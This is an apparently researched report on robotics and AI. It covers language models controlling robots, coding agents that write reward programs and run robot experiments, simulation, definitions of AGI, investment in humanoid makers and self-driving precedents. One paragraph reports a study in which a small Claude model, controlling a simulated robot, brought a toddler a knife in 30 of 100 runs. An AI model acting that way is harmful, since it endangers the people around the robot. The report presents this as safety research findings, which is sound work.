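If general progress carries over to robots, models that are better at other things should also be better at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with higher coding scores usually had higher robot ratings. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

But the two newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are much better at controlling robots than their coding scores predict. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points, which on Playground's scale means 6.2 times the odds of beating a rival on the same test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still fits the pattern. Its coding percentile is 84, up from 64 for an earlier version, and its robot rating is 70 points higher, or 1.5 times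 the odds. Playground suspects that some laboratories now train their models specifically for robots, though it can't show this from public results. If Playground is right, general progress helps, but the recent jump came mostly from companies deciding to work on robots.

Good judgement in text also carries over to robots less well than expected. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and such failures often came from misunderstanding the surroundings. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

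Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Williams quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement, and Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who thinks such models are too slow to react to sudden changes. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT site, acknowledges that the models are slow and unreliable but expects that both problems can be solved.

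For now, the two kinds of model work best together. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 16%. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected them, they succeeded 26% of the time, and 54% when GPT-6 Astra had also studied demonstrations. In the July tests by Berman and colleagues, which used earlier general models, a policy usually did better alone than with a language model supervising it.

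### AI that writes control code and rewards

A slow model can control a fast robot if it writes the program in advance. Berman and colleagues found that several models could write a controller that balanced a simulated four-legged robot, although most of them did badly when they had to command its motors directly. Nie and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra turn a few demonstrations of a task into reusable blocks of code, each of which checks whether it has worked. The robot could then combine these blocks for new tasks without retraining. Their system scored 99.9% on a standard simulated benchmark. A faster policy can take over skills the robot has already mastered.

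AI can also write rewards, the success signals a robot learns from. When Physical Intelligence's robots practised making espresso, people had to judge each attempt and put things back. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave this work to coding agents. The agents used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write programs that could tell the two apart. For threading a zip tie, the program used two camera views to check that the strap had gone through the head. The agents also wrote routines that put the objects back after each attempt. People still had to assess these programs and suggest improvements, but only once per task.

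### AI that does robotics research

After that, the agents worked on their own. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran experiments on real robots and studied the recordings to see what had gone wrong. The robots learned to push a T-shaped block into place, fit pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut a zip tie, with success rates of up to 99%.

That figure allows up to eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot with about a 40% chance of success per try would reach 99%. They weren't independent, because the robot could see what had gone wrong and adjust. For the pins, the agents also had to reach 50 successes in a row. So the robots had become reliable at finishing these tasks, but not necessarily on the first try, and a factory might not have time for retries.

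The experiment also shows how working with real robots slows research. All three coding agents solved the block task in simulation, but two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and movement varied from one attempt to the next. Eight robots with eight agents were faster than one of each, but not eight times as fast. The time needed fell from about five hours to two for the block, and from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes for the pins. The robots often sat idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or summarised one another's work.

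In software, AI progress can speed up further progress, because a model that is better at coding is also better at improving the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that this doesn't automatically apply to robots. A robot that grasps more reliably is no better at editing its own training program. Any feedback loop has to go through a coding agent, as it does in Xiao and colleagues' system, so better robots mainly help by making experiments quicker and cheaper.

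### The physical bottleneck

Suppose that 60% of the time spent on robotics research is software work, such as writing code and analysing results, and the other 40% is physical work, such as running robots and repairing them. If AI makes the software work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a project that took 100 days will take 6 + 40 = 46. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

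1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Here that is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if the software work took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, so research could never go more than 2.5 times faster.

Better simulation changes the shares, because it turns physical tests into software. If researchers could do half of the physical work in simulation, the physical share would fall to 20%, and the same AI would make the whole about 3.6 times faster:

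| Physical work that moves into simulation | Physical share left | Overall speed-up | Ten years of research would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2.2 times | 4.6 years |
| Half | 20% | 3.6 times | 2.8 years |
| Three quarters | 10% | 5.3 times | 1.9 years |
| All | 0% | 10 times | 1 year |

Labs can also speed up the physical work by buying more robots. If eight robots did the original 40% two and a half times faster, roughly the gain in the block experiment, research would go about 4.5 times faster even without better simulation.

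The 60% and the factor of ten are illustrative, since nobody has measured either across robotics. But if research sped up by even a factor of 2.2, a forecast of 2036 that assumed today's pace would move to about 2031. The speed-ups in the last column apply only to research. They don't shorten the time needed to build reducer factories, agree safety standards or find out whether a robot hand lasts a year.

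### How far simulation can go

Vedder is among the more optimistic. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects robots to follow the same path as language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Robots would go through the second stage in simulations built from the real world, and the improved policy would then go back to real robots. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) writes for Nvidia that simulation is now helping researchers teach robots delicate jobs such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Nvidia has an interest in this claim because it provides the simulation software.

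Lee is more sceptical. Figure used years' worth of simulated practice, collected in a few hours, to train a robot to walk, and the real robot could then walk without any changes. But Lee says training in simulation doesn't work as well for many other tasks, and that similar gaps between training and reality explain why AI has changed most office jobs less than it has changed programming.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra support parts of both views. Its results with rigid objects on real robots matched those in simulation, but cloth and plugs were much harder. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, researchers have shown that simulations can predict real results for short tabletop tasks, but not for long household chores. Simulation will therefore probably speed up research on moving boxes and metal parts before it helps much with laundry.

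General AI could help close the gap, since Williams expects roboticists to use models like Astra to build new simulated environments. But someone has to check each simulation against real objects. For example, a model can write a towel simulation in minutes, but checking its accuracy requires measurements of real towels.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers have argued that AI can't become truly general without a body.

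In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing wrote that one sure way to make a thinking machine would be to give it cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical limbs and let it roam the countryside, finding things out for itself. He thought this would be too slow and impractical, so he preferred to start with a "brain" that had little or no body and try it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He had the most doubts about learning languages, which seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

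Brooks took the opposite view at MIT in the 1980s. He built insect-like robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each linking sensors to motors without a central model of the world. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued from evolution, as Moravec had, that reasoning should be fairly simple to add once a machine could perceive and move. He therefore thought researchers should build complete robots that operate in the real world and make them gradually more capable.

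LeCun's position is often confused with this one. He argues that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, which is a reason to train AI on video and other sensory data. A machine could do much of that learning without a body. LeCun's example is a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the largest language models train on, yet the child understands the physical world far better than they do.

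The evidence so far mostly supports Turing's strategy. Models trained mainly on text and images have become good at nearly everything on his list, including the languages he doubted. Brooks expected reasoning to come after movement, but it came before. More surprisingly, some of what these models learned also helps them control robots. In one test, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase. The robot's gripper blocked the view, so the model moved the free arm until its wrist camera could see the opening. Human demonstrations rarely include this move, because the operators usually watch with their own eyes.

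However, the same model accounted poorly for its own body. In the simulated kitchen, it held the refrigerator door open with one arm but couldn't reach around the door with the other. When it let go to reach in, the door swung shut. It kept adjusting the same movements instead of standing somewhere else. If companies now train general models on robot tasks, as Playground suspects, later models will be weaker evidence of what AI can learn without a body.

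The weaker claim that general intelligence needs to act and see what happens may still be true. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes block-building tasks that agents based on the strong models of March 2026 couldn't solve, and suggests the main obstacle was poor exploration. But an AI can also interact with a simulator or a computer. If that is enough, AI could become general in most respects long before robots are good at manual work.

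### How definitions change the date

Whether that would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed one that covers mental tasks and doesn't require physical ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which, read literally, includes a lot of manual labour. The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* treats "Physical AGI" as a separate goal.

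One of Metaculus's long-running questions on general AI requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A weaker version has no robot task. Forecasters have generally expected the version with the car to be met several years later, but its other requirements are also harder, so the robot task explains only part of the gap.

Adding a physical task to a definition of AGI can make a forecast later but not earlier, because AI then has to pass every test in the definition. A consistent forecaster's median date for AGI therefore can't be earlier than their median for any single test. The Metaculus estimates for robots are August 2030 for building a computer and August 2032 for building a small house. Someone who accepted both dates and expected AI to match people at all mental work in 2028 would forecast AGI in 2028 if the definition included no physical task,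 in 2030 or later if it included building a computer, and in 2032 or later if it included building a house.

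## How forecasts steer investment and research

An investor who expects robots to run households by 2030 will pay far more for a robot company than one who expects them in 2040. The company spends the money on robots, recordings and researchers, and the results make the early date look more or less likely to the next investor. Forecasts can therefore bring robots sooner by attracting money, but only if the available methods can produce the results.

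### How a date becomes a valuation

A simple way to value a company that earns almost nothing today is

V = pW ÷ (1 + r)^T

where W is what the company would be worth if its robots succeed, p is the chance that they do, T is the number of years until then, and r is the yearly return that investors want. As a made-up example, suppose that W is $500 billion, p is 20% and r is 20%. If success is five years away, the company is worth about $40 billion today. If it is ten years away, the company is worth $16 billion. A delay of about four years costs investors as much as halving the chance of success.

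The same price can also reflect quite different beliefs. An investor who thinks success is ten years away but 50% likely would pay $40 billion too. So a high valuation is weak evidence that investors expect robots soon, because they may just think the payoff would be enormous.

### Figure from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 investors valued the humanoid maker Figure at $2.6 billion. In September 2025 they invested more than $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. The backers included Nvidia and the investment arms of Intel and Qualcomm. All three companies make chips, so they would gain from a robot boom even if Figure lost to its competitors.

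Sales can't explain the fifteenfold rise in Figure's valuation over 19 months. Figure says it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024, according to The Robot Report (2026). F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026), a yearly review by a venture capital firm, reports that Figure's robots worked for 1,250 hours in a pilot at BMW and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Even if they worked as fast as people earning $40 an hour, their work was worth only about $50,000.

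Activant Capital, another investment firm, still describes Figure as a company without revenue. It points out that Figure's $39 billion valuation is more than the $38 billion in humanoid sales that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2035, and more than the roughly $36 billion market value of FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots. The comparison with Goldman's forecast is a little unfair, because it covers one year's sales and a company can be worth many years of profits. The comparison with FANUC, which has about $5.5 billion in yearly revenue, is fair.

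Figure spent much of its effort on data. The month it raised the money, it announced its plan to train robots on video of people. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had 37.5 million videos and 210,000 people uploading more each week. The company says it takes in 81 minutes of training data every second, or about 117,000 hours a day. At that rate, it would match Nvidia's million-hour collection in nine days.

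At the 100 yuan an hour that the expert in EconoTimes gave, filming on this scale would cost about $600 million a year. Preparing the footage at that expert's prices would cost another $3 billion or more. Figure has just over $2 billion in cash, so either it has found a much cheaper way to prepare video or it can't keep filming at this rate for long.

Figure has also built its 1,000th Figure 03, which it says costs 90% less than the previous model. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, calls its newest AI model "baby AGI". The robots and videos show that the investment produced what it was meant to, but they don't yet show that the robots can do more paid work, which would support an early date. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure's last valuation was still $39 billion in December 2026, and Adcock was promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar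 homes. That promise is useful because outsiders could check it.

Physical Intelligence has raised its valuation without any sales. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors valued the company at $11.5 billion earlier in 2026, and that by late October it was discussing a round of at least $1 billion at about $20 billion. Investors had become more interested after the company began letting outside developers try its latest models on 13 October. Skild AI, a rival, was valued at $14 billion in January, and by September its sales were running at over $100 million a year. If the talks succeed, Physical Intelligence will be worth more than Skild was in January. Investors seem to be paying for technical results and for what they expect to follow from them.

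### How much money has gone in

F-Prime's count of venture funding is the most useful because it separates humanoid makers and developers of robot foundation models from the rest of robotics. Funding for these companies rose from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $2.0 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025. The count covers only companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, so it leaves out China, whose companies make nearly all humanoids.

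*Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports F-Prime's newer figures for robotics as a whole, which include driverless cars and military robots and don't give a separate total for humanoids and robot models. The article lists seven 2026 rounds for companies working on humanoids and robot models, totaling $4.9 billion and including $1.4 billion each for Skild AI and NEURA Robotics. Generalist raised another $400 million in June, according to *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026), and Agile Robots raised $500 million in November. These nine rounds put the 2026 total at a minimum of $5.8 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, so the full total is almost certainly higher than the year before.

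Investment totals for robotics as a whole vary widely. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* counts 1,009 deals in 2025. The investor Prosus Ventures (2026) forecasts a much higher total for 2026 than F-Prime does. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* gives third-quarter figures for each year from the data company Crunchbase.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
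|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | Humanoids and robot models, without China | $6.1 billion | At least $5.8 billion (the nine rounds above) |
| State of AI | Humanoids | About $3 billion | – |
| F-Prime, as reported by Faisal | All robotics | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion by the end of September; $60.7 billion projected |
| PitchBook | All robotics | $27.6 billion | – |
| Prosus Ventures | All robotics | – | $55 billion by August; $89 billion projected |
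| Crunchbase, as reported by Institutional Investor | Robotics start-ups, third quarter only | $4.3 billion | $9.9 billion |

Investment totals vary partly because they cover different regions and partly because they differ on what counts as a robot. VerWey's *Physical AI* warns that one widely used total is probably too high because it includes any deal "with exposure to" robotics. Quoting $60 billion or $89 billion as investment in humanoids overstates the amount several times over.

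Investment is also concentrated in a few companies. In F-Prime's data, 29 rounds of more than $150 million made up two thirds of robotics funding in 2025, while the total from rounds below $50 million had hardly changed in five years. Funding for warehouse and delivery robots fell from $1.8 billion in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2025. Warehouse picking was the only handling task that Rivière and Denain found in full commercial use, so investors have been moving away from robots with a proven use towards general-purpose robots that might one day do any task.

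### Why a prediction of falling investment failed

State of AI, which publishes a yearly review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products customers wanted. Instead, investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI marked the prediction as a miss and explained where its reasoning went wrong.

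State of AI's doubts about the robots may still turn out to be right, but it was wrong to assume that investors would wait for proof. They were buying an option, a stake that would pay off hugely if language-model methods turned robots into a general platform. An investor who puts in $1 billion can lose only that billion, and can decline to put in more if the robots disappoint. State of AI also says that funding can run years ahead of the evidence, sometimes out of exuberance and sometimes because there is no other way to pay for factories and data collection.

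That account is sensible, but it gives no way to tell the two apart while investors are still putting money in. State of AI makes a better, practical suggestion, which is that forecasters specify whether they mean technical ability, repeat orders, profit per robot or investor demand, because these can move in opposite directions for years. It now tracks whether customers renew their contracts, how busy the robots are, and how often people have to step in.

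### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Robotics companies kept announcing deals after the Nasdaq fell. A week later, Agile Robots of Munich said it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). On 18 November, Humyn Labs, which supplies data for training robots, raised $47 million (Dotson, 2026, *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap between AI training*).

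Agility Robotics also went public in the week of the fall. On 2 November, shareholders of Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed company set up to buy another business, approved a $2.5 billion merger with Agility, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC* (2026). Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq days later. Their price should be a useful guide from now on because it is updated every day, while a private company can keep an old valuation for years.

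None of this shows that robotics is immune. Investors usually agree the terms of a round weeks or months before it is announced, and companies don't announce rounds that fall through. F-Prime's projection leaves $9.9 billion for the last quarter of 2026, compared with an average of $16.9 billion a quarter over the first three. Most of that drop is due to a single $16 billion round for Waymo, without which the earlier average was about $11.6 billion.

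The fall could still affect robotics companies through their investors. Nvidia has backed both Figure and Agile Robots, and Alphabet's growth fund has backed Physical Intelligence. If their shares kept falling, investors like these would have less to spend on start-ups just as the start-ups found it harder to raise money elsewhere. A slump in chatbots and data centres could therefore delay household robots even without a technical setback in robotics.

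### Governments and their target dates

In guidelines published in November 2023, China's industry ministry predicted that humanoids would be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric cars. It set targets of mass production by 2025 and an internationally competitive industry by 2027. In March 2025 the premier's annual work report named embodied AI as an industry of the future. That month the government also announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which it expected to draw in about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years.

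Chinese companies did start making humanoids by the thousand in 2025. Unlike an analyst, a government can pay to make its forecast come true. But its money can only ensure that the robots are built. Companies can meet an output target by selling robots to laboratories, shops and public bodies, whether or not the robots are good at manual work.

In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned of a bubble in which very similar products crowd the market and squeeze out research, though the commission didn't say that humanoids had no future. If these companies all develop similar walking robots, they can spend a lot without making much progress on hands.

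Other governments have chosen very different dates. In 2025, South Korea launched an alliance of companies and universities to make the country a leader in humanoid robots by 2030. Japan's Moonshot research programme aims for robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people by 2050. These dates are goals, so they give little evidence of what officials expect, but they do affect what gets funded. A programme with a 2030 deadline will tend to buy robots and data, while one that ends in 2050 has time to study touch.

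In the United States, private investors have led the funding of robotics. In 2025 the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group whose members would benefit from a national robotics strategy, called for one with a federal office to run it. The usual arguments for public support are competition with China and a shortage of workers. Activant Capital, for example, cites 380,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs and a workforce in which 26% are over 55. Forecasts of retirement are much more reliable than forecasts of robots, because the people who will retire by 2035 are already working. But retirement forecasts show only that employers will want robots, which was already likely.

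VerWey, writing for American policymakers, quotes market forecasts for humanoid robots of $38 billion in 2035, from Goldman, and $5 trillion in 2050, from Morgan Stanley. The market would have to grow by nearly 40% a year for 15 years to get from the first figure to the second. VerWey calls such numbers speculative and uses the electronics maker Foxconn to show how company plans can also mislead. Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would put a million robots in its factories by 2014, but it had installed 40,000 by 2016.

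### What the money does to research

Researchers published about 258,000 robotics articles from 2018 to 2023, and the yearly number grew by 47%, or about 8% a year, according to VerWey. The count includes every kind of robotics, not just robot learning, and most of the growth came before the humanoid boom, so the boom can't have caused it. China produced 28% of the articles and the United States 16%, though the American ones received about twice as many citations each. Seven of the ten most productive academic institutions were Chinese, but none of the ten most productive companies was.

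The effect of the money is clearer in what researchers work on and whom they work for. Academics from Stanford and Berkeley helped found Physical Intelligence in 2024 with former DeepMind researchers. The biggest datasets now reach a million hours and come mostly from companies.

Universities can't compete at that scale. A $1 million research grant would buy 10,000 hours of finished video at roughly $100 an hour, if the laboratory spent nothing on staff or robots. Figure says it collects that much video about every two hours. But many useful experiments cost far less. The shirt-folding robot in *ALOE* started from 150 demonstrations, *The Curse of Precision* used simulated arms, and several of the touch sensors in *TacO* cost $35 or less.

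Investors' money can also pull attention away from touch, reliability and safety. Researchers did publish many experiments with touch in 2026, and it is missing mainly from the huge datasets, because people filming chores at home usually wear a camera but no pressure sensors. If touch turns out to be essential, much of that footage will be worth less than its owners expect.

Reliability gets less attention because proving it is slow and dull, while a video for investors needs only one successful attempt. Safety work gets less attention for the same reason, and because it can delay a product. Figure is facing a lawsuit from a former head of product safety, who says it dismissed him after he warned that its robots could badly injure people. Figure disputes this, and one lawsuit can't show how the industry treats safety. But any company whose next round of funding depends on an early date has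 an incentive to give safety less attention.

### Whether universities would spend it better

Brooks thinks investors and technology companies would probably reach their goals sooner if they cut their spending on training humanoids to a fifth and gave all of it to university researchers. As a rough guide, a fifth of the $6.1 billion F-Prime counted for 2025 is $1.2 billion. By comparison, the United States offered up to $70 million when it launched its National Robotics Initiative in 2011.

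The argument follows from Brooks's view of touch. If nobody knows how to record what a fingertip feels, a hundred small groups trying different sensors are more likely to find a way than one company filming a hundred times as many chores. AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 advance in image recognition, is a good precedent. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

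The opposing argument is that some results appear only at a scale no university can reach. In DYNA's lockbox test, the robot never managed to turn the key until its model had trained on a million hours of human video. At $100 an hour, that much video would cost $100 million. A university group would have had to stop long before that, and could reasonably have concluded that video doesn't teach robots to use keys. Language models are a precedent, since companies found out what very large ones could do by paying to train them.

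The two sides are partly talking about different problems, since large companies are better placed to find out how far a known method goes and universities are better placed to look for a new one. Brooks is probably right that too little money goes to the search for new methods, since funding for small companies has also been flat. But the claim that a fifth of the money would achieve more is a guess, and whether it is right depends on how close the known methods are to their limit.

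Companies also have less reason to share what they learn. Generalist, for example, hasn't published the exponent of its scaling law. Nvidia's release of 100,000 hours of recordings is more helpful because it lets universities train on data they could never have afforded to collect.

Investors do support some variety in forecasts, and a company can raise money on a fairly modest one. The Shanghai start-up Psibot reached a valuation of $1.48 billion by developing world models for robots, according to *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026). In July 2026 its founder expected embodied AI's "GPT-2 moment" in about two years. GPT-2, a language model released in early 2019, impressed researchers but was of little use to other people, and ChatGPT followed nearly four years later. On the same timetable, robots would have their ChatGPT moment in about 2032.

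### The self-driving car as a precedent

Investors have paid for a similar promise before. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. By 2018 General Motors was planning a robotaxi service for the following year, and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, the GM subsidiary that was developing it. F-Prime's figures for later private funding, which leave out Cruise in 2024, show how unsteady the money was:

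| Year | Funding for self-driving vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.6 billion | |
| 2022 | $4.0 billion | Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed |
| 2023 | $2.2 billion | |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | Waymo raised $5.6 billion of this; GM gave up on robotaxis |
| 2025 | $0.9 billion | |
| 2026, first months | $16 billion | All of it went to Waymo, at a valuation of $126 billion |

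Investors put about $25 billion into these companies from 2021 to 2025. F-Prime considers Waymo the only one in the West with a robotaxi or trucking service of meaningful size. A3 notes that very few of the early companies survived until the next generation appeared.

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

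Self-driving cars did arrive, but later than the 2019 date some people had predicted, and most of the investors who believed that date lost money. Funding for self-driving cars fell by 77% between 2021 and 2023, yet Waymo kept going because its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to wait. Amazon, Google and Tesla are in the same position in robotics. A crash in robot funding would therefore probably not stop the work, but it would close many smaller companies, including some with unusual ideas about robot hands or touch.

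Robots should bring in revenue earlier than driverless cars did, because they can start work behind a fence, on jobs where a mistake does little harm, such as dropping a towel. A robotaxi has to be very safe before its first ride without a driver. But a maker of general-purpose humanoids has to master hundreds of jobs, while Waymo had to master only one. Waymo could also buy finished cars from carmakers with a century of experience, whereas nobody yet knows how to make durable robot hands for general-purpose work.
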